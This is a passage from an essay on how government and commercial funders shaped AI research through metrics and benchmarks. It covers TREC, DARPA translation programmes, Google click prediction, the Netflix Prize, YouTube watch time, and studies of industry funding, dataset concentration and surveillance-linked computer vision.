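Harman persuaded DARPA to share the new collection with outside researchers. This led to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST first held in 1992. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that the largest test collection in common use before then had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC had about 750,000. Liberman, whose consortium assembled the material, recalls in Language Log's *TREC* (2025) that the work involved truckloads of old computer tapes, some in formats that were almost impossible to read. The full collection eventually held 1,077,909 documents.

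NIST says that during TIPSTER's first phase, from 1991 to 1994, recall in document detection rose from roughly 30% to as high as 75%. Extraction improved less, with recall rising from 49% to 65% and precision from 55% to 59%. Intelligence agencies gave the resulting tools to their analysts. TIPSTER ran out of money in 1998, but TREC continued and had 11 contests in 2025.

TREC also helped people outside intelligence work. NIST says that most commercial search engines use technology first shown there. In a NIST-funded study, Rowe and colleagues put TREC's cost between 1991 and 2009 at about $29 million, and estimated that each dollar brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The return is much less certain than the cost, because it is based on a survey that asked researchers to put a value on TREC. Nearly all of the American respondents had used its data, so they were likely to think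 well of it.

The same respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's interview with Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. He praised TREC for reviving research on search, but said it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections were much smaller than those of the search companies.

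Web queries were also much shorter, averaging little more than two words, while a TREC topic could run to several paragraphs. People searching the web were less likely than an analyst to read hundreds of results. Web pages also link to one another, unlike TREC's newspaper articles. TREC added web searches later, but its original design suited professional searchers. Much of what researchers learned from TREC about ranking documents was still useful to search companies, which could adapt it for less patient users.

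### Arabic and Mandarin into English

DARPA's speech programmes in the early 2000s also had ambitious numerical targets. One programme, EARS, was a response to stalled progress in recognising telephone conversations. According to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, it aimed to cut the word error rate on these conversations to a fifth of its existing level within five years. DARPA also wanted transcripts that were easier to read, with punctuation and capital letters and without the speakers' hesitations. Word error rate would not normally measure those improvements.

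A later programme, Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), combined speech recognition with translation. Its purpose was to make Arabic and Chinese speech and text accessible to people who knew only English, particularly in the military, according to *GALE Project* by the Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval, one of the research groups involved. NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* specifies translation from Arabic or Chinese into English. The metric was an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, much as word error rate does.

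DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN, to develop automatic translation. The Southeast Missourian's *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* explains that DARPA could drop the worst team after each annual evaluation, or cancel the whole programme. The goal for 2010 was almost instant translation with 90–95% accuracy, which, according to the newspaper, might be impossible even for humans.

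BBN reported that in the third year it met DARPA's targets for all four kinds of Arabic material: newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. In Chinese it met only the target for web text, though it came close on the others. BBN was reporting on its own contract, but its admission that it missed three targets makes the report more believable. Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing* says BBN received $17 million for the fifth and final year and still hoped to reach 90% accuracy.

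The military used monitoring systems without waiting for the programme to reach its final target. While the programme was still running, AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that a dozen were in use around the world, including in Baghdad. The systems could follow an Arabic news channel such as Al Jazeera and translate it automatically. AFCEA put the accuracy of existing translation techniques at about 75%. A translation too rough to publish can still be good enough to show which broadcasts deserve a human translator's time.

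### Terrorist networks and office assistants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA wanted software that could uncover terrorist networks by combining information from many sources. Alspector and Dietterich explain that the programme it started in 2002 represented people, places and organisations as points in a network, and known relationships as lines between them. The task was to predict which lines were missing. This task was not specific to terrorism, and researchers later used the tools to study ordinary social networks and to build databases from news stories and web pages.

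The most useful method was probabilistic. Daphne Koller, then a young researcher at Stanford, had favoured it in an earlier DARPA programme built mainly around logic. She persuaded that programme's manager, Dave Gunning, to fund her, and recalls that her results led DARPA to include probabilistic methods in its plans for the terrorism programme. DARPA chose the problem, but Koller influenced its view of what a good solution would look like.

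In 2003 DARPA began a programme to build an assistant for office workers that would organise email, schedule meetings and help to prepare presentations. The Army used part of the resulting system to automate routine work in its command posts, such as preparing for the morning briefing. Some of the researchers helped to found a company called Siri, whose voice assistant is now part of Apple's products. Its founders originally wanted users to teach it new procedures, but the commercial version did fewer things more reliably. Military staff do a lot of ordinary office work, so the programme had an obvious civilian use.

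### The Air Force and MIT

The US Air Force has sponsored public challenges through a partnership with MIT that began in 2019. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes seven of them. The programme's organisers wrote the article with Air Force funding, so it is better evidence of what the Air Force wanted than of how much the challenges achieved.

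One was about satellites that stay above roughly the same part of the Earth. Entrants had to work out from a satellite's movements when it changed its behaviour and what kind of engine it was using. Of the 126 teams that registered in 2024, 35 submitted solutions. The organisers ranked them mainly by the F2 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

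A system with 90% recall and 60% precision scores about 0.82, while one with 60% recall and 90% precision scores about 0.64. The metric therefore penalises missed manoeuvres more than false alarms, which is sensible for monitoring satellites. The winning team scored 0.95 on the public test data but 0.81 on the hidden data. Most of the training examples were simulations, while most of the hidden test data came from real satellites, and the organisers report that entrants had difficulty moving from simulated to real data.

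Another challenge was to recover a radio signal from interference on the same frequency. The metric was the share of bits (the ones and zeros in the message) that came out wrong. With interference and noise about 60 times as strong as the signal, the organisers' own neural network got roughly one bit in 1,000 wrong, while a standard method got more than one in ten wrong. Better reception matters to an air force and to anyone whose devices share crowded frequencies.

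The tornado challenge was the most obviously civilian task. Its dataset has more than 200,000 radar samples from nine years of American weather, including storms that look like tornadoes on radar but aren't. The organisers mention that tornado threats have increased in the south-eastern United States, where there are several military bases, but people living near the bases need warnings just as much. A neural network trained on the data detected tornadoes more accurately than the traditional algorithms in use.

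Other challenges dealt with network traffic, data centre operations and how well language models handle long texts. In a contest for MIT students, a simulated robot searched a university building for an object meant to represent a pizza. The winners' robot found it in 86 of 100 attempts.

| Programme | Main sponsor | Date | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third MUC, terrorism reports | DARPA | 1991 | Recall and precision | 40–50% recall, 55–65% precision for the leading systems |
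| Sixth MUC, names in news | DARPA | 1995 | Recall and precision | 96% recall, 97% precision for the best system |
| TIPSTER, document search | DARPA, Defense Department, CIA | 1991–1994 | Recall and precision | Recall rose from about 30% to as high as 75% |
| GALE, translation into English | DARPA | Third year of five | Edit distance | BBN met all four Arabic targets and one of four Chinese targets |
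| Satellite behaviour | US Air Force | 2024 | F2 score | 0.81 on hidden data for the winner |

### What the scores left out

Intelligence work often depends on a single name, and speech recognisers were bad at recognising names. Janet Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, warned that systems replaced rare, important words, with high confidence, with common ones that sounded similar. Word error rate gave these mistakes no extra weight. The researchers proposed a programme to build systems that could detect words outside their vocabulary. They also wanted research on everyday noise and on languages with too little recorded speech to train a system by the usual methods.

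GALE also left out languages the US military needed, including French, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese, Punjabi, Russian and Urdu. Soldiers who talk to local people need translation in both directions, and a test of translation only into English can't show whether a machine would help them reply.

The MUCs did not test how easily a customer could adapt a system to a new subject. In 1995 a team of specialists could do it in a few weeks, which was a real improvement. But Grishman and Sundheim write that customers wanted people with less expertise to do it in a few hours or days. The two researchers were not sure how a contest could measure that, because most teams took several days just to study the instructions.

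The 1991 test also had no way to score whether a report was true. A system got full marks for recording that the Extraditables had claimed responsibility for the kidnapping in Medellín, whether or not they had done it. DARPA later paid for data on that problem through a programme called AIDA. Cieri and colleagues describe the collection, which contains thousands of documents, images and videos about subjects such as relations between Russia and Ukraine and the COVID-19 pandemic. It focuses on disinformation and conflicting accounts of the same events, and its labels show which claims support or contradict one another.

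## What did advertising and consumer internet companies choose to optimize?

NIST had to pay retired analysts to judge whether a document was relevant. An internet company gets a cruder judgment for free whenever someone clicks on an advert, ignores it or gives up on a video. Google, YouTube and Netflix built their systems around records like these. They could also test a new version on some of their customers, which a defence agency could rarely do.

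### Predicting a click

Advertisers on a search engine typically pay only when someone clicks, so before showing an advert, the search engine needs to estimate how likely a click is. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google did this. When someone searched, the system gathered the adverts whose keywords matched the search. An auction then used the advertisers' bids and each advert's estimated click rate to decide which adverts to show, in what order and at what price.

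People ignore most adverts. If they click on 1% of them, a program that always predicts "no click" is right 99% of the time, but it is useless to the auction because it treats every advert the same. Google's engineers instead trained their model to reduce log loss, which scores the predicted probability:

log loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, and y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. If the person clicked, the loss is −log p, which is large when p is low. If not, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is large when p is high. Over many views, the average loss is lowest when p matches the true click rate.

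If an advert has a true click rate of 1%, a model that always predicts 1% has an average log loss of about 0.056 (using natural logarithms), while one that always predicts 4% has about 0.073. Yet both models are 99% accurate, because any predicted chance of a click below half counts as predicting "no click".

The difference matters a great deal in an auction. Suppose a page has room for one advert, and advertisers pay exactly what they bid for each click. The search engine multiplies each bid by its advert's predicted click rate and shows the advert with the highest result.

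| | Bid per click | True click rate | True earnings per view | Predicted click rate | Predicted earnings per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert A | $2.00 | 1% | 2 cents | 4% | 8 cents |
| Advert B | $1.00 | 3% | 3 cents | 3% | 3 cents |

The search engine should show B, but the model's mistake leads it to show A. The mistake costs 1 cent per view, or $10 million over a billion views.

If the model had doubled both click rates, B would still have won, by 6 cents to 4. But Google needs accurate rates, not just the right order. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) explains that Google's system often shows no adverts, so it has to compare each advert with an empty space. Real auctions also use predicted click rates to set prices, so a bad estimate for one advert can change what a different advertiser pays.

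### What worked at Google

The 2013 model was simple but had billions of weights, one for each feature, such as a word or a country. For each search and advert, it added up the weights of the features present and converted the total into a probability. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples.

Clicks are rare, so each one is more informative than a non-click. McMahan and colleagues kept every search that led to a click but only a fraction of the rest. If they kept one in ten of the searches without clicks, they counted each one ten times so that the sampling wouldn't skew the predicted click rates. Training then took much less computation, and accuracy barely changed.

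Some methods that had worked well elsewhere failed on adverts. Dropout, which randomly hides part of the input during training, had given promising results in image recognition, but it did not improve predictions on adverts and usually made them worse. McMahan and colleagues thought this was because an image contains a lot of overlapping information, while an advert supplies only a few features and a noisy label.

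By 2022 Google was using a multi-layer neural network to predict clicks on search adverts. It had been trained on more than 100 billion examples and had to make well over 100,000 predictions a second. Dozens of engineers could be working on a single model. Their main metric was the chance that a clicked advert had received a higher prediction than an unclicked one from the same search. They chose this metric because it tracked Google's business results well, and they then added a version of it to the training objective, so the model was trained partly to improve it.

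That change improved accuracy more than the other techniques they compared:

| Change to the model | Gain in accuracy | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the order of adverts as well as log loss | 0.81% | Under 1% |
| A better method of adjusting the weights | 0.44% | 10% |
| A component that combines features | 0.18% | 3% |
| Doubling the size of the neural network | 0.13% | 36% |

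These gains look tiny, but the engineers considered anything above 0.1% significant. They also write that improvements on published benchmarks rarely carried over directly to their system. They cared far more about scores on the company's own traffic than about their place on academic leaderboards.

### Public click data and MLPerf

Outside researchers needed click records to work on click prediction, but companies usually kept them private. Criteo, a French advertising company, released some of its own in 2014 for a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The contest ranked entries by log loss. Criteo later published a much larger set of click records, with the meaning of the features disguised.

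Those records became part of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that chip makers and cloud companies use to compare their hardware. Its training tests measure how long a computer system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. The recommendation test used movie ratings until 2020, when it switched to Criteo's records and a model that Facebook had published.

To do well on this test, a chip maker therefore needed hardware that could predict clicks quickly. Much of that work involves looking up entries in huge tables, which strains a computer's memory more than recognising images does. MLPerf also had tests on images and language, so click prediction was only one of several influences on hardware design, though a direct one. Criteo did not have to pay any chip maker to take part.

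### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It also offered a $50,000 progress prize each year to the best team. The company released 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 movies. Nearly 99% of the possible pairs of customer and movie had no rating. Almost half of the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one movie had only three ratings.

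The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²]

Squaring the errors makes large mistakes count for more. Four predictions that are each wrong by one star have an RMSE of 1. Three perfect predictions and one that is wrong by two stars also have an RMSE of 1, although their total error is half as large.

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each movie's average rating gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525, and contestants had to lower that by 10%, to 0.8572. Netflix held back about 2.8 million ratings and secretly divided them in half. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on one half, and the other half decided the prize. This made it harder to win by adjusting a program to fit the leaderboard.

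More than 50,000 people took part. One of them, Brandyn Webb, who used the name Simon Funk, published a simple and effective method during the contest. It describes each movie and each customer by a short list of numbers, which the program learns from the ratings. One number might end up reflecting how violent a movie is, and the matching number for a customer how much that person likes violence. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds the results. Webb's method alone scored 0.8914 on the leaderboard half.

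The Netflix Prize ended in a tie on 26 July 2009, after almost three years. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, scored 0.856704 on the deciding half of the held-out ratings. A rival alliance, The Ensemble, scored 0.856714, but the rules counted only four decimal places. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier. Netflix said the winning entry had arrived 24 minutes before the deadline.

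### How much of the winning work did Netflix use?

Netflix used some of the early work but not the final winning system. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, explain that the winners of the first progress prize had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, for an improvement of 8.43%. Netflix chose the two best, a method like Webb's and a type of neural network. Together they had an RMSE of about 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.5%, so the other 105 algorithms added less than one percentage point. Netflix adapted the two to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and was still using them in 2012.

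The final system combined hundreds of models. Amatriain and Basilico, who worked at Netflix, say the company tested some of the system's new methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then Netflix was becoming a streaming service. DVD customers chose carefully, waited for the post and might later submit a rating. Streaming customers could try several titles in one evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. Predicting star ratings had become less useful to the company while thousands of people were still competing to do it.

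Netflix still got good value for its money. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quotes Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, as saying that the company was getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour." The prize also influenced research well beyond the contest. Feuerverger and colleagues write that, in large part because of the contest, there was too much published research on such problems to list in full. Orr and Kang see the prize as a shift from government-run evaluations to industry-run contests, in which a place on the leaderboard became the goal. They argue that the leaderboard ignored the cost of building and running a system, the same cost that kept the winning system out of use.

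Netflix announced a second $1 million contest on the day it awarded the prize, with data that would have included customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. The company cancelled it, fearing legal consequences, after researchers showed that someone might be able to identify customers in the first dataset even though Netflix had removed their names.

### From stars to subscriptions

By 2015 Netflix judged its recommendations mainly by whether customers kept paying. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how the company tested a new algorithm by giving it to a random group of members, usually for two to six months, and comparing them with members who had the old one. Most members already stayed, so raising retention by even 0.1 percentage points required a very good improvement to the recommendations. Detecting a difference that small would take about two million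 members in each group, in a test where half the members stayed. Netflix therefore also measured how long people watched, which was strongly correlated with whether they stayed.

These tests sometimes contradicted common sense. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, a political drama. People tended to prefer the list that looked more relevant, which included the original British series, but members responded better to the one that gave more weight to popular titles. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both Netflix employees, estimated that recommendations and personalisation saved the company over $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. They do not show how they calculated this figure.

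They also admit that viewing time is a flawed measure. A member who finds a good series may watch it for weeks, while one who finds an equally good movie watches for two hours. Counting hours gives the series far too much credit, but counting different titles probably gives the movie too much.

### Why YouTube stopped counting clicks

Google's YouTube, which earns money from advertising, originally designed its recommendations to maximise views. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, engineers had used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views shot up. But users often skipped quickly to the next video without finishing the one they were watching. YouTube acknowledged in a 2012 post that its system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails", over those that held people's attention.

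In March 2012 YouTube began recommending videos according to how much they would add to a person's total viewing time, including videos watched afterwards. It later did the same for search results. YouTube said that longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found, and that it gave video creators more opportunities to earn money. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* adds that advertisers did not want to appear next to videos with misleading thumbnails.

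Views fell sharply, as YouTube had expected. Softpedia reported that total viewing time also fell, although the average time people spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube, however, said total viewing time increased immediately. YouTube had better data than Softpedia, but it also had a reason to present the change as a success.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a later version of the system, in which one neural network picks candidate videos from the whole collection and another ranks them. The ranking network learns from clicks, much as Google's advert model did, but each click counts in proportion to how long the person watched. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that a clicked video has a weight equal to its viewing time, and an unclicked one has a weight of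 1.

Suppose that YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each:

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Click rate | Minutes watched per person shown | Total minutes ÷ people who did not click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 100 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 50/900 = 0.056 |
| Video B | 50 | 6 | 5% | 0.30 | 300/950 = 0.316 |

A system that maximised clicks would recommend A, which might have a misleading thumbnail. With the new weights, the model learns the quantity in the last column, which is close to the average viewing time as long as most people don't click. The system therefore recommends B. YouTube could keep the same kind of model and switch from clicks to minutes by changing how much each example counted.

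### Did these objectives give people what they wanted?

The companies reasonably defended their choices by saying that they followed what people did. McMahan and colleagues argued in a conference talk that search advertising gives the search engine and its users the same interests, because an advert that nobody clicks on earns nothing. Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, told Business Insider that whether people kept watching seemed a better estimate of the value they were getting. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt made the strongest version of the argument. They thought maximising Netflix's revenue was close to maximising the value members got from the service, because its income came entirely from subscriptions that members could easily cancel.

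It is hard to blame advertising alone for the focus on viewing time, because Netflix had no advertising income then and still ended up measuring much the same thing as YouTube. But Netflix could check viewing time against whether people kept paying each month. Most YouTube viewers paid nothing, so they had no subscription to cancel if they felt they were wasting their time.

YouTube's history gives good reason to doubt that following users' choices is enough. People chose to click on the misleading videos too, and YouTube concluded that those clicks were a poor guide to what they valued. A thumbnail can win clicks more easily than viewing time, but someone can still watch for an hour and wish they hadn't. Critics can fairly infer that a system trained on viewing time may promote videos that are hard to stop watching, whether or not people are glad to have seen them. These company accounts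 do not document how often that happened.

People can also choose only from what a company shows them. Google's models learned from clicks on adverts that earlier models had selected, and McMahan and colleagues warn that, because of this feedback loop, there is no theoretical guarantee that adjusting the predictions will make them accurate. Netflix had a similar problem when it tested new algorithms on old viewing records. An algorithm that recommended very different titles did poorly in these tests because members had never had the chance to play them. The live experiments were more reliable, but they still compared only the options Netflix had thought of.

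### Did advertising pay for very large neural networks?

Google and Facebook earned most of their revenue from advertising in the 2010s, and both became leading centres of AI research. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over AI because it benefited more than its rivals from large datasets and powerful computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. They write that large technology companies invested heavily in both and so replaced the government as the most important outside influence on the field.

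Google trained its 2022 advertising model on its own AI chips, called TPUs. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes computing systems that Google built for advertising models, and cites work on a chip that Meta designed for its recommendation systems. So advertising and recommendation gave these companies both the money and a direct reason to develop AI hardware.

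Predicting clicks less clearly favoured very large neural networks. In 2013 McMahan and colleagues chose a single layer over the deep networks that another team at Google was developing, because this let them handle more data and more features. In 2022 doubling the size of the network was the least effective of the changes in the table above, and required by far the most additional computation. Anil and colleagues also decided against attention layers, the main component of modern language models, because simpler methods gave a better balance of accuracy and computation on short searches and headlines. They discarded more than three-quarters of their training data because the extra examples added little.

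Google had good commercial reasons to limit the computation these models needed. Any extra calculation has to be repeated for every advert the system considers while the user waits. The models still had billions of weights, but most were stored in tables, and any one prediction needed only a few of them.

Video recommendation fits the theory better. A summary of Covington and Adams's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) reports that wider and deeper networks produced better results, and that the networks predicted viewing time better than older methods did. YouTube therefore had a direct use for larger neural networks when Google's advertising team was still finding reasons to limit them.

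Advertising probably helped the development of large neural networks more through its profits than through its technical problems. Click records are little help in teaching a program to write an essay or recognise a cat, but advertising profits could pay for researchers and computers to work on both. Money also came from other businesses. Microsoft earned most of its income from software and Amazon from retail, and the graphics chips that researchers used for early deep learning existed because people wanted better video games. Without advertising, large neural networks might have arrived later or at different companies, but nobody has a comparison that would show how much difference advertising made.

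## Do funders change the direction of the whole field?

Netflix's prize drew more than 50,000 people to one problem, but a single contest is weak evidence about a field that publishes tens of thousands of papers a year. To study the field more broadly, researchers have counted funding acknowledgements, datasets, patents and conference sponsors. They found that companies have become much more involved in AI research, and that a few institutions supply most of its datasets. It is harder to tell whether the field would have developed differently with other funders, because there is no comparable field that had them.

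### How many papers do companies pay for?

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded under 2% of the papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures count any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so they could include small start-ups as well as the "Big Tech" of the title.

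Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies no longer needed conferences to get attention, so the decline after 2020 may not mean that they had lost interest. Meta and OpenAI, for example, released their reports on LLaMA and GPT-4 without going through a conference.

Besides their own researchers' salaries, companies contribute computing power, private data and access to models, and acknowledgements often miss these too. A team at MIT looked at authors' employers instead. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, 38% of papers at ten top conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. That is more than three times the 11% that acknowledged company funding in 2020. But an author's employer may have had little to do with a paper's topic, so 38% could be too high an estimate of the share of papers that companies paid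 for, and 11% is probably too low.

The acknowledgement data have other weaknesses. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, was missing from the database, so the researchers used another conference instead. One person decided which funders were companies, and when there was too little information about a funder, that person recorded it as no funder.

### Are company-funded papers more influential?

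Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funder. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites earlier research that found a similar pattern, with papers involving companies receiving about twice as many citations as others. Some of the other measures that Gnewuch and colleagues use are less convincing.

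They report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. To get these figures, they divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which a group has h papers with at least h citations each. Because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, this method penalises large groups.

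If a group has four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations, its h-index is 2, which is 50% of its number of papers. A group with two copies of each paper has an h-index of 3, or 37.5% of its eight papers, even though its papers are cited just as often on average. There were about five times as many publicly funded papers as company-funded ones, so some of the gap between 12% and 4% comes from the difference in group size.

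The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

A different measure, the citation preference ratio, asks whether a group gets more citations than its size would predict:

citation preference ratio = citations received / citations expected from the group's share of papers

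If company-funded papers were 10% of all papers and received 15% of citations, their ratio would be 1.5. Their actual ratio had passed 1 by 2021, but unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with medians of 86 and 10. One possible explanation is that the database did not record the funders of many older papers, so it may count some of the field's classics as unfunded.

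Company-funded papers favoured citing their own group less than publicly funded or unfunded papers did. Gnewuch and colleagues still describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded research 2 percentage points more than the average for all three groups. The papers it cited were only about three months newer than those cited by unfunded research, with an average age of 4.8 years against about 5.

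Even a reliable citation gap would not show that companies had changed the field's direction. Meta's paper on PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, gets many citations because many people use the software, including people working on problems that don't interest Meta.

### Who supplies the datasets?

Datasets may be a better guide to influence, because a researcher who adopts one also adopts its creator's choice of what to include. Koch, Denton and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institutions that introduced them in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). Twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of those uses. The records came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that Facebook researchers had created.

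They also measured how far each research community concentrated on a few datasets, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. G is 0 if they used every dataset equally and 1 if they used only one. If they used one of four datasets seven times and the others once each, x̄ is 2.5 and G is 0.60. The median G across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

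Many researchers used datasets designed for a different task from their own. In the typical computer vision task, about 72% of papers borrowed a dataset from another task, compared with 27% in language processing. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. A sponsor who pays for a set of photographs to test one ability may therefore unintentionally influence research on another.

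Face recognition has the clearest links to particular funders. Four of the eight leading datasets were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for about a third of uses. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a controversy over privacy.

For the other tasks, the study identifies the institution that introduced a dataset, which may not be the one that paid for it. A university could have built its dataset with money from a defence agency. Concentration can also arise without anyone trying to steer the field, because researchers need shared data to compare results and few institutions can afford to collect and label millions of images. Koch and colleagues suspect that these institutions influence the field's agenda, but write that testing this was beyond the scope of their paper.

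### Who has the people and the computers?

Companies' advantage is greater in staff and computing power than in published papers. Brookings reports these changes:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired by industry | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by industry, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

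The benchmark figures cover 20 tests of abilities such as recognising images and translating text. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Canada's public computing service for researchers could meet only 20% of the demand for graphics chips. Academics who wanted to try a different approach at a similar scale would have struggled to get the equipment.

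Money explains much of this. US federal agencies allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019. The MIT team proposes public computing services and better-funded academic posts. It is criticising an industry that helps fund it, including Microsoft and IBM, but its members are also academics who could benefit from the funding they propose.

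This advantage may narrow the range of research. Brookings cites work suggesting that private-sector researchers concentrate on deep learning and give less attention to health care and to AI's ethical and social effects. Gnewuch and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% in publicly funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones. Publicly funded papers also drew more on theory.

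Selection probably explains some of this. A company with thousands of graphics chips has good reason to hire people whose methods need them, and a mathematician whose work needs little computing power has less reason to apply.

### Has computer vision turned towards surveillance?

Armies, police forces and advertisers want machines that can recognise people. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference, published from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

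Scimex also claims in its headline that most vision research is "for spying on people", which goes too far because a system that stops a car from hitting pedestrians also extracts data about people. The fivefold increase is in the number of papers, not their share, and vision conferences grew enormously over those decades.

A narrower definition gives a very different result. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used software to identify the tasks in roughly 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. Only 5.5% dealt with any of six surveillance tasks, which included recognising faces, reading emotions and counting crowds. Acharya and colleagues left out general methods such as object detection, and the term "video surveillance", because these covered too many other uses.

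Both results can be right, because Acharya and colleagues measured what authors said they were working on, while Kalluri and colleagues measured what inventors later did with the work. A paper on detecting objects could be left out of the 5.5% and still be used in a patent for tracking shoppers. About half of the vision papers from 2019 involved general-purpose tasks, so a police force could benefit from much research it never funded.

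Neither study connects papers to their funders, but the surveillance share stayed roughly level from 2015 to 2019, while companies' acknowledged funding of AI papers grew several times over. If company money was pulling vision researchers towards these six tasks, it had little effect on their combined share. Papers on one of the tasks, recognising the same person in different videos, did rise from 150 a year to almost 600, and researchers in China wrote 56% of them. But China's researchers devoted about 6% of their vision papers to surveillance tasks in both 2015 and 2019, close to the world average.

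### What do conference sponsors get for their money?

Companies also sponsor the conferences where computer vision researchers present their work. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored three leading conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found evidence of military work for 29% of the sponsors and of surveillance work for another 15%. About a third of these did not advertise the connection.

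Those figures describe the sponsors' businesses, not the research they supported. A large company could count as military because of one contract that had nothing to do with the conference. One researcher did most of the classification, mainly from English-language sources. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation.

The history also makes it hard to tell whether sponsors steered the research or were attracted by it. From 2009 to 2011, more than 78% of the sponsors of the main American conference had military ties, but there were few sponsors then. Many more companies became sponsors over the next few years, most with no known military ties. Surveillance companies became more common among the sponsors from about 2014, when deep learning was making face recognition much more accurate. They may have come because the research had become useful to them.

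Sponsorship packages at the European conference were cheap, at €3,000 to €10,000 in 2004 and £5,000 to £17,500 in 2020. A sponsor could display its products and meet potential recruits, but the fee would not pay for much research.

A small prize can attract a lot of work. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, offered €2,000 in prizes and labelled the images for a contest at the European conference. Entrants had to verify people's identities accurately while reducing differences in accuracy between genders and skin colours. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions, which works out to little more than a euro of prize money per submission.

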